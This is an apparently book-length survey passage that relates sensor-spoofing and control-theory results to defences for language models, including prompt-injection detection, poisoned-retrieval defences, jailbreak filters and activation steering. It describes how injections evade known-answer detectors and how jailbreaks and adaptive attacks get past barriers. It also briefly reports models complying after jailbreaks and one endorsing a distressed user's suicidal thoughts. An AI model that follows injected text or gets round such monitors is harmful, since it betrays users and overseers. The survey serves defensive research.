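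In tests by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, the basic version flagged up to 10% of clean inputs on some tasks and missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised. Their own system, also called DataSentinel, uses a second model that they trained to be easier to hijack, so that an injection would be more likely to make it fail the test. They alternated between optimising attacks against this model and retraining it. The system raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks of each of the nine existing types they tried. It did worse when the attacker wanted the application to do its usual task but give a wrong answer, such as approving a spam message.

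Liu, Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector except the key. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping the key secret isn't enough. The key is in the same prompt as the suspect text, so a model that has followed instructions in that text can still output the key. The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess a random seven-letter key, which has about 8 billion possibilities.

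Choudhary and colleagues wrote injections to evade the test, without using the model's weights. DataSentinel caught about 1% to 13% of them for six of the seven kinds of injected task. It caught 54% for the seventh, summarising, which had been part of its training. The injections then worked on the main model up to 88% of the time. Making the second model easier to hijack improved detection of existing attacks by only about 1% over the unmodified model and reduced detection of the new ones by up to 88%.

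The attacker therefore must not know how the test works, which is much harder to keep secret than a key. A developer can generate a new key for each page, but published descriptions of the method include the wording of the test, and Liu, Jia and colleagues assumed that attackers would know it.

Known-answer detection is also weaker than the heater bursts. An attacker who replays recorded thermometer readings can't make them respond to a burst. But the model's response to an injected instruction can depend on the test, because both are in the same context. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that more training can solve the problem, because the second model has to obey injected instructions to fail the test but disobey any that would make it pass.

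## Can a correct estimate be recovered when some inputs are false?

An alarm may reveal that some readings are false, but the plant still needs an estimate to run on. *Resilient estimation* is the task of recovering the correct estimate despite false readings. The attacker can falsify a limited number of sensors in any way, and the defender doesn't know which ones. Whether the defender succeeds depends on how many sensors are still genuine. The same count helps show when a language model could recover from false text.

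### Outvoting the false sensors

In the three-sensor example, all the sensors measure one quantity, whose true value is 10. If an attacker changes one reading to 13, the average rises to 11, but the *median*, the middle value, is still 10. If the attacker changes it to 1,000, the average rises to 340 and the median is still 10. An attacker who sets two sensors to 13 moves the median to 13, so three sensors can correct one false reading but not two.

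Fawzi and colleagues prove the general rule for linear systems without noise. If the attacker controls at most q sensors, the defender can recover the state from T rounds of readings exactly when

|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible states, A describes how the state changes from one round to the next, and C converts a state into sensor readings. The expression between the bars counts the sensors whose readings would differ in at least one round, so any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. When q = 0, this condition is ordinary observability.

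Suppose two states, a and b, would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. An attacker can make half of those sensors read as they would in state a and the other half as they would in state b. Either the state is a and the second half is false, or the state is b and the first half is false. Both explanations require q false sensors, so the defender cannot tell from the data which is true.

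Suppose two different states could each explain the same readings, with at most q sensors false in each case. Then at most 2q sensors are false under one explanation or the other. If the two states should produce different readings on more than 2q sensors, at least one of those sensors is genuine under both explanations. That sensor would have to give two different readings at once, which is impossible, so only one state can explain the readings.

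The rule counts only sensors whose readings would differ between the two states. Suppose a car has two satellite receivers and a speedometer. The speedometer reading doesn't depend on position, so two states that differ only in position differ on just two sensors, and one false receiver is enough to make the position unrecoverable. Taking more readings from the same sensors can raise the number of false sensors that the defender can correct, but in a system with n state variables, that number stops growing after n rounds.

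For almost all linear systems, a correct estimate can be recovered if and only if fewer than half of the sensors are false. A system with three sensors can tolerate one false sensor, a system with ten can tolerate four, and a system with two can tolerate none.

### Searching for the false readings

The best possible method chooses the state that requires the fewest false sensors to explain the readings. If the readings are 13, 10 and 10, a state of 10 requires one false sensor and a state of 13 requires two, so the method chooses 10. The obvious way to find this state is to try every possible set of false sensors. Ten sensors with up to four false ones give 386 sets, but 100 sensors with up to 49 false ones give about 6 × 10^29. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

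Fawzi and colleagues therefore use a *convex relaxation*, which minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a computer can find the best solution by repeatedly moving to a lower total. When three equally weighted sensors measure one quantity, the solution is the median of their readings. Minimising the sum of the squared disagreements would give the average, which a single large enough error can shift by any amount.

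The relaxation can fail where the full search succeeds. It needs any difference in state to have a smaller total effect on any q sensors than on all the others. Suppose one sensor reads ten times the quantity and two read it directly, so a true value of 1 gives readings of 10, 1 and 1. An attacker changes the 10 to 20. The relaxation minimizes total disagreement with the readings, which is 10 for an estimate of 1 and 2 for an estimate of 2, so it wrongly returns 2. The full search returns 1, because that estimate requires only one sensor to be false. Rescaling the first sensor would fix this small example.

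Both methods assume that the defender knows A and C. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) study how to learn A from a record with some false entries. Each false entry spoils two comparisons, one with the entry before it and one with the entry after. *RobustLDS* too replaces an impractical search with relaxations. It proves a limit on the error of one method, but if a fixed share of the record is false, the limit doesn't shrink to zero as the record grows. The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which entries to falsify without looking at the data.

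### Counting the sources in a prompt

If a model's context holds ten documents that each bear on a question, the right answer is in principle recoverable with up to four false documents. If only five of the ten bear on the question, at most two of those five can be false.

A context written entirely by one user counts as one source, however long it is, so there is no other source to correct false inputs with.

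If one web page gives a medicine's dose as 10 milligrams and another gives 20, a model can detect that at least one is wrong but can't tell which from the pages alone. In general, detecting q false sources requires more than q relevant sources, so that at least one genuine source contradicts the false ones, and correcting the error requires more than 2q. With only two sources, a defender who knows which one to trust can still correct the error by ignoring the other, as when a model follows its system prompt over a web page.

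### Whether models outvote false examples

Worked examples in a prompt are also sources, and a model that combined them well would ignore one false example among eight. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four small models on tasks they could do only by learning from the examples. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used. The researchers replaced one example's answer with the result of a different operation.

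This single change reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Accuracy still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. The drop also depended on the false example's position, although all the examples were equally informative. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the false example 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B.

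Probes found both the true and the false operation in the models' early and middle layers, and a single answer emerged only in the late layers. When Jiao and colleagues switched off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, performance improved by more than 10%. The models evidently contained enough information to override the false example but weighted that information poorly.

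Training can make a model better at recovering a correct estimate when some inputs are false. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a transformer to choose between options with unknown rewards, using only the record of its past choices and their rewards. They trained it together with attackers that falsified some of the rewards. Against such attackers, the transformer collected more reward than standard algorithms, including ones designed to withstand false rewards. It had learned a resilient procedure that it could apply to new problems without further training. But the attackers could alter only a fraction of the rewards and were penalized for large changes, and no theorem bounds the harm a stronger attacker could do.

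Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a theorem for an easier problem. A simplified transformer trained against slightly altered questions can approach the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on new tasks of the same family. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. A transformer trained in the ordinary way can't do this however much data it gets. However, the attacker in the theorem alters only the final question. The theorem requires the examples to be genuine, like readings from guarded meters, so it doesn't cover false ones.

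### Answering from one document at a time

If a model can't be relied on to outvote false text, software outside the model can do the voting instead. So far, this approach has mainly been used in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant ones in the model's context. The model normally reads them all together, so a single malicious document can determine the answer.

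*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which runs the model on each document separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. An attacker who adds k documents can give the runner-up at most k extra votes, so the winner still wins if it leads by more than k votes among the genuine documents.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest." One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing the documents. Another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate runs. Since no probability is greater than 1, k documents can add at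 most k to any token's total, whereas ordinary in-context learning doesn't limit how much one source can contribute.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B with ten documents, using voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest. The guarantee in the last column holds whatever the attacker writes in one of the ten documents, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

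| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence lowers accuracy slightly on questions with short answers and by about ten points on biographies, where keywords lose too much information. Adding up probabilities instead brings the biography score back to 70.6 but lowers the guaranteed score to 38.8.

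The guarantees are much weaker than four false documents in ten might suggest. Xiang and colleagues point out that the genuine documents containing the answer have to outnumber the malicious ones, and many retrieved documents don't contain it. In their tests with Mistral 7B, the guarantee fell as they allowed more malicious documents and reached zero at five out of ten. The guarantee also applies only to a set of test questions with known answers and clean documents, so someone with a new question can't tell whether it is one of the 34%.

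Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. With Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, a standard prompt injection succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary RAG, 12% against the keyword version of RobustRAG and 5% against the probability version. With Mistral 7B, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Each run reads only one document, which kept the total from reaching ten times as long.

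The same kind of counting can protect against altered training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a method from 2020, trains separate models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. One altered item can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so a winner with a lead of at least 2k + 1 still wins after k items are altered. With ten voters, even a unanimous result is safe against only four altered items. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts the idea to free text. Because a change of wording is often harmless, it certifies only that an attacker can't cause any output in a chosen harmful set.

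### Keeping the documents that agree

Later methods try to identify and remove the false documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, then uses a small model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It gives the language model the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. This is close to the full search for false sensors, since keeping the largest consistent set means rejecting the fewest documents. Twenty documents form about a million possible sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

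If the contradiction test is always right, this method keeps exactly the genuine documents whenever they are in the majority, the same requirement as for sensors. Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect test. If at most a fifth of the documents are false and the test's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a false document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

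The required error rates are hard to meet. With eight genuine documents, the test has to report a false contradiction between two of them less than about 6% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues used misjudges about 9% of the sentence pairs in a standard collection and 30% in a deliberately difficult one, although not all of these errors are false contradictions.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the cost of running the language model on every document. They convert each document to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, form every possible subset of n documents, and look for the subset at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all the subsets. For K documents of which ε are false, they need the clean subsets to be in the majority:

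C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. Ten documents form 45 pairs. Two false documents leave 28 clean pairs, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. Working with pairs therefore reduces the number of false documents that the method tolerates from four to two. On one set of questions with 20% of the documents false, PRA-RAG gave the right answer 71% of the time and the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Its theorem limits how far false documents can move the combined representation, which is not a guarantee that the answer is right.

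*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the *geometric median*, which extends the median to many dimensions by taking the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. It runs each document with the question through a separate model and measures how the document changes that model's activations. It then subtracts what the documents have in common, finds the geometric median of what is left, and discards documents that lie far from it. The language model itself runs only once.

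Quan and colleagues prove that the method removes every false document if the genuine ones are in the majority and the false ones are far enough from them in the activations. The result depends heavily on the second condition. They argue that a false claim leaves a trace that an attacker can't erase by rewording, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish this for every false document. The method also measures disagreement rather than falsehood, so if most of the documents were false, the genuine ones would be the outliers.

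An attacker may need only one false document. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) shows that defences which look for similarities among several false documents can miss a single one. Its defence restricts the model's attention between documents, so they influence one another less even when the model processes them in a single run.

### Ten documents by one author

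All these methods count documents, but the theorem counts sources, and one person can publish ten pages on ten websites.

Suppose each of ten retrieved documents has a 20% chance of being false. If the chances are independent, at least half are false about 3% of the time. If a single author wrote all ten and deceives readers 20% of the time, the whole set is false 20% of the time, and taking a majority vote across the documents will not reveal it. Quan and colleagues note that attackers can write false documents that agree with one another, which defeats a simple check for consistency.

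Retrieval makes this worse because the ten documents aren't a random sample. The attacker writes pages to match a particular question, so a handful of false pages among millions can fill most of the top ten.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a search engine gives. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it hard to corrupt many of the top results, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. When two sets of mutually consistent documents are equally large, they keep the set with the higher-ranked documents. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can place malicious documents at any rank, and they don't treat rank as evidence, though they agree that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine.

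Documents the attacker doesn't control may not be independent either. If eight news sites reprint one press release, a single error in it gets eight votes. Counting the press release only once would require tracing where each claim came from, which none of these methods do. The same language model also answers from every document, so if it misreads a common phrase, it may repeat the mistake across enough documents to give the wrong answer a majority.

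### Erasing and altering parts of a prompt

When one person writes the whole prompt, a guarantee must depend on some other limit, such as how much of the text the attacker can add. Two methods from 2023 use such a limit.

*Erase-and-check* removes parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, erasing 0 to 20 tokens from the end gives 21 versions, one of which is the harmful request alone. The method therefore catches every such attack on a request that the filter would have flagged without the added tokens.

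The number of checks depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. If three extra tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, removing three tokens in every possible way gives 161,700 versions to check. Each check can also raise a false alarm. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would block 19% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks. The real figure should be lower, because the versions are so similar that the filter will often give the same result for all of them.

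*SmoothLLM* makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This works against attack strings that fail when a few characters are changed. With 11 copies, an attack that survives the changes 20% of the time succeeds in most copies only about 1% of the time, but one that survives 80% of the time does so about 99% of the time. The vote strengthens whatever most copies do, and the copies aren't independent sources because they all come from the attacker's prompt.

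An attack in plain English is likely to survive SmoothLLM's changes to the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the questions given to five language models by deleting, replacing or misspelling words, or by inserting irrelevant sentences. The models often gave the right answer anyway, and misspellings did less harm than deletions or replacements. This ability lets a model answer an honest user whose prompt SmoothLLM has altered, but it should also let the model understand a persuasive harmful request altered in the same way.

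### Guarantees over a whole conversation

Both methods protect a single input, while an attacker in a conversation can try again on every turn. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to extend such guarantees to k turns. Suppose that, from any safe point in a conversation and against any permitted attack, the model has a probability of at least p of remaining safe for one more turn. The chance of remaining safe for two turns is then at least p × p, and for k turns it is at least p^k. With p = 0.95:

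| Turns | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

These are lower limits rather than predictions. Most turns in a real conversation are probably safer than the worst case, but the proof must cover an attacker who reads each reply and finds the worst case every time. Nobody can prove a better limit without further assumptions. If each turn were independently safe with probability p, p^k would be the exact answer.

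The paper proposes two ways to improve on p^k. One divides conversations into clusters of similar states, called *modes*, and treats moves between modes as the risky steps. In its example, p is 0.9 and a conversation has 20 turns, three of which change the mode. The model stays safe with probability 0.98 on a turn within a mode and 0.7 on a turn that changes it. The guarantee is then 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 = 0.24, twice the 0.12 from 0.9^20.

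The other uses *safety persistence*, the assumption that on every turn, with probability at least β, the model stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. The guarantee becomes β^k, which the paper presents as an improvement when β is greater than p.

With exact values, though, β can't be greater than p, because staying safe and keeping a distance is at most as likely as staying safe, and both probabilities refer to the worst attack from any safe state. Similarly, in the example with modes, if the model really had at least a 98% chance of staying safe and in the same mode from every safe state, p would be at least 0.98, and the simple formula would guarantee 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67. The new formulas can therefore help only when the available estimate of p is too low.

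In tests, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed safe more often than the formal guarantees required, even against an attack that escalates gradually over the conversation. But the guarantees cover only messages within a few character edits of a reference message (five in the main experiments), so they don't apply to an attacker who writes each message from scratch.

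## Can a model be kept safe after its estimate has been moved?

Even if false text gets past every defence and changes what a language model infers, the developer can still limit what the model does as a result. In the heated room, for example, an engineer could add a rule that the temperature must never fall below 15 degrees, whatever the controller commands. Control engineers have a standard way of writing such rules, and several groups have adapted it to language models.

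### A limit on each step

A *control barrier function* gives each state a score, h, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. For the room, h can be the temperature minus 15. A rule then limits how far the score can fall in one step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If the room is at 16 degrees, h is 1. With η = 0.3, the next score must be at least 0.7, so the room can cool to 15.7 degrees but no further. The step after that can take it to 15.49. The permitted drop keeps shrinking, so the score never becomes negative. At 25 degrees the same rule allows a drop of 3 degrees, which leaves the controller free to do almost anything. If the room is already too cold, at 14 degrees, the next score must be at least −0.7, which forces the temperature back up.

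A *safety filter* is software that checks each action the controller proposes and changes only those that would break the rule. This works only if there is always at least one available action that satisfies the rule. If the heater is too weak for a cold night, temperature minus 15 isn't a control barrier function for that room.

It isn't obvious that a language model always has such an action. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat each token's activations as a point that moves through the model's layers. They add one token to the front of the prompt and let a controller move it freely. Their score is a fixed limit minus a classifier's toxicity rating for the text, including the predicted next token. They prove that controlling the added token is enough to keep toxicity below the limit for almost every choice of the model's attention weights.

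The added token affects the last one only through attention, so moving it first changes how fast the toxicity rises or falls, as brakes change a car's speed before its position. The model must therefore start in a safe state where the toxicity isn't already rising toward the limit too quickly. The proof also assumes that the classifier's outputs are correct. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to others and report no experiments.

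### Filtering a conversation

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a barrier that treats each turn of a conversation as one step. The state is a list of 768 numbers, all zero at the start of a chat. After each user message, a small neural network computes the new state from the previous state and a numerical representation of the message's meaning. They trained this network so that the state would help predict the meaning of the model's reply.

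A second network uses the state and the user's new message to predict how harmful the reply will be. Its score is the probability of a harmful reply minus the probability of the most likely safe rating, so a negative score means safe. The filter blocks the message if the score plus a chosen safety margin is zero or more.

The training data came from 5,327 conversations with GPT-3.5 that used four jailbreak methods. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Training also pushed the earlier parts of each conversation into the safe region, on the assumption that an attack becomes dangerous only in its last three turns.

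The test used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and allowed up to eight turns for each attack. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| | No barrier | Margin of 0 | Margin of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack succeeds | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Crescendo succeeds | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| Opposite-day succeeds | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
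| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 9.35 | 9.23 | 8.77 |

The stronger setting stops many more attacks, but the exam score falls by 24 points because a blocked question counts as a wrong answer. Most of that drop comes from raising the margin by a thousandth. About a quarter of the exam questions that GPT-4o could answer must therefore have had scores within a thousandth of the boundary, so the barrier barely distinguishes them from attacks.

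Miah and colleagues later tested the barrier as a rival to TRACE, their own defence, and got worse results. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 74.9% to 50.6%. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.5% and ICON's from 86.7% to 7.5%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 90.8% to 85.8% and Chain-of-Attacks' from 98.3% to 87.4%. With the barrier, the model fully answered 82.5% of the harmless but sensitive requests in one collection, down from 93.2%, and the share hardly changed in another.

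Miah and colleagues conclude that the barrier transfers to some styles of attack but not others. Whether an attack was in the training data doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. Hu and colleagues' training data included Crescendo but not ICON, and Crescendo still succeeded 60.0% of the time in the retest.

### Correcting the activations

A filter on messages can only block or allow them. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, *BarrierSteer*, that changes the model's activations while the model writes a reply. The method treats the activations at the model's 20th layer as the state and each new token as a step.

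To learn the barrier, Tran and colleagues collected harmful and harmless replies and recorded the activations at every token. They gave each token the label of its whole reply, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful reply counted as unsafe. They then trained a five-layer neural network to give a score that is zero or positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. If the score is negative during a reply, the software makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the barrier rule. A formula gives this change directly, so each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds.

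They trained the barrier on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and tested it on 80 others, using the same nine attack methods for both. They kept a tenth method, which adapts to the defended model, for testing only. Each cell below gives the figure without BarrierSteer and then with it:

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
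|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The known attacks almost stopped working, with little drop in performance, except that Qwen2 lost nearly half its maths score. The adaptive attack, which better indicates what a determined attacker could do, still worked about half the time on Gemma, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs.

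Developers can make the corrections stronger. On Qwen2, a tenfold increase reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 13%, but the model then refused 60% of harmless requests.

Developers can also combine barriers. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers, each on a different kind of harm, and merged them with a formula close to taking the lowest of the 14 scores. The merged score can be non-negative only if all 14 scores are. Without a barrier, Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8% of a mixed set of requests. This fell to 4.7% on average with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14.

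### Recovering instead of refusing

Refusing to act can be dangerous too. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next command, the car will hit the obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore built a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

Its score is the closest the agent would come to failure if it did its best to avoid failure from now on. If a car's safest route passes 5 metres from one obstacle, 2 from the next and 4 from the last, the score is 2. If every route ends in a crash, the score is negative, even if the crash is several seconds away. A monitor that checks only the next action would miss the danger until it was too late to steer away.

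The guardrail is a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, that reads a text description of the scene. The state is the model's internal representation of that text. Pandya and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in simulators, using actual outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, rather than labels on text. If the predicted score for the agent's proposed action is zero or less, the guardrail replaces that action with the best-scoring one it can find.

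The guardrail steered a simulated car by itself and reached the goal in 77.3% of trials, but crashed or left the road in 18.8%. A version that had the car's exact position instead of a text description reached the goal in 85.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training reached it in 39.5%. In a shopping task, the agent had to remove enough items from a cart to stay under $50. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training and seven for GPT-4o.

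These success rates account for any loss of usefulness, because a car that stops safely without reaching the goal doesn't count as a success. By this measure, a guardrail that could only halt the car was no better than none. In another test, the guardrail advised a second language model standing in for a human driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but the guardrail had to intervene on 62% of the steps.

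The method needs a simulator that gives reliable outcomes, which is much easier to build for a car than for a conversation. The experiments also did not include an attacker.

### Drift away from the assistant

A model's persona can change in a long conversation even if nobody is attacking it. To measure this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. They call the resulting direction the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default persona as a helpful assistant.

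In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. Drift makes harm more likely but doesn't always cause it. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question, its position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

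To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use *activation capping*, which despite its name sets a minimum. If a reply's position along the axis is below the minimum, the software raises it to the minimum. With a minimum of 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays at 7. This is the barrier rule with η = 1, which allows any movement within the safe region but none beyond its edge.

In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, steering by a fixed amount only shifts the starting odds, so enough examples can outweigh it. Examples can't push the model below a minimum on the axis, however many there are, but they can still change its persona in directions the axis doesn't measure.

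Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 1,100 jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result is probably a little optimistic. Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it.

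They also replayed a conversation in which a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and gradually withdrew from other people. The original model eventually endorsed the user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model treated them as a sign of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with others.

### Clearing the context

A developer can also delete the text that moved the estimate. In the earlier illustration, 36 harmful examples raised the log-odds of a bad persona from −6 to 0. Clearing the whole context would return the log-odds to −6, and keeping nine of the examples would leave them at −3.

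Changing the subject can have some of the same effect. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. In one conversation, a jailbreak had led Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it consistently complied with harmful requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, its position returned to the normal range for an assistant, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials. The jailbreak was still in its context, which may be why it complied in the other half. Lu and colleagues didn't test the effect of deleting it.

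Clearing the context also deletes legitimate information from the user, and it can delete evidence of an attack. TRACE rarely found signs of manipulation at the start of an attack, so if a service cleared the history every three turns, the model might never have enough evidence to detect the attack. The dialogue barrier has a similar weakness, since its state returns to zero whenever the attacker opens a new chat. A service could avoid this by clearing the model's context but keeping the full record for a separate monitor. These measures don't help against an attack that fits into a single prompt.

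A summary preserves more of the conversation, but it may keep the false estimate too. A Kalman filter's estimate and variance are a kind of summary. After the forged reading of 30 degrees, the filter has an estimate of 25 and a variance of 2. An engineer who later learns of the forgery can't undo it from those two numbers, because they don't show what the reading was.

If a misled model summarises its own conversation, the summary could likewise contain its false conclusion without the text that led to it. An instruction from a web page might also reappear in the model's own style, and Ye and colleagues found that jailbreaks were more likely to succeed when they imitated a model's reasoning. These are reasons to expect trouble, but the effects have not been measured.

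### When the barrier relies on a false estimate

A barrier can fail to keep a system safe if its estimate of the state is wrong. Suppose the room is really at 16 degrees, but forged readings have raised the estimate to 21. The barrier's score is then 6 instead of 1. With η = 0.3, the barrier allows the estimate to fall to 19.2, a drop of 1.8 degrees. If the error stays the same, the room cools to 14.2 degrees, below the 15-degree limit, while the barrier's score is still 4.2, well above zero.

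The guarantee would hold if the engineer knew how wrong the estimate could be. If the error is never more than 5 degrees, the engineer can subtract another 5 from the score. An estimate of 21 then gives a score of 1, the next estimate must be at least 20.7, and the room can't be colder than 15.7. The drawback is that the heater keeps the room above 20 degrees even when all the readings are genuine. Resilient estimation can provide this limit on the error if enough of the sensors are genuine, but a conversation with one user has no second source from which to get the limit.

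Pandya and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They note that one internal state of the agent could correspond to several states of the world, and that a strict guarantee would require all of those world states to be safe. To keep the theory simple, they assume that each internal state corresponds to just one world state. Even without an attacker, their guardrail approved 44% of the driving actions from which it couldn't recover.

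Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if no message the user could send would take it out of the safe region, either on this turn or the next. The proof treats a reply as safe whenever the network predicts it will be. Nobody can check every possible message, so they assume that known attacks contain the worst ones, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks could get around the filter.

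Their experiments offer only limited reassurance. A barrier trained without ActorAttack or Opposite-day still reduced both attacks' success rates on Llama 3 8B by more than half. In a test with an adaptive attacker, the success rate against GPT-3.5 rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. But that attacker wrote three versions of each message and sent the one the barrier rated most dangerous, whereas someone trying to get past the barrier would send the one it rated safest.

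Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier being correct and covers the model's activations but not the text it writes. Activations can be misleading in the way the objection predicts. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe missed most injected actions, apparently because the agents represented them as authorised, so a barrier built on that probe would have let those actions through.

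So none of these papers establishes a guarantee against unseen attacks. Such a guarantee is easier to get when the score depends on something ordinary software can measure. In the shopping task, the score is the budget minus the cart's total, and a program could read that total from the shop's records without using a language model. An injected web page could still deceive the agent, but it couldn't make the program approve an overspend. A score that depends on what a user intends to do with an answer can't be checked this way, because there is no record of that intent to read.
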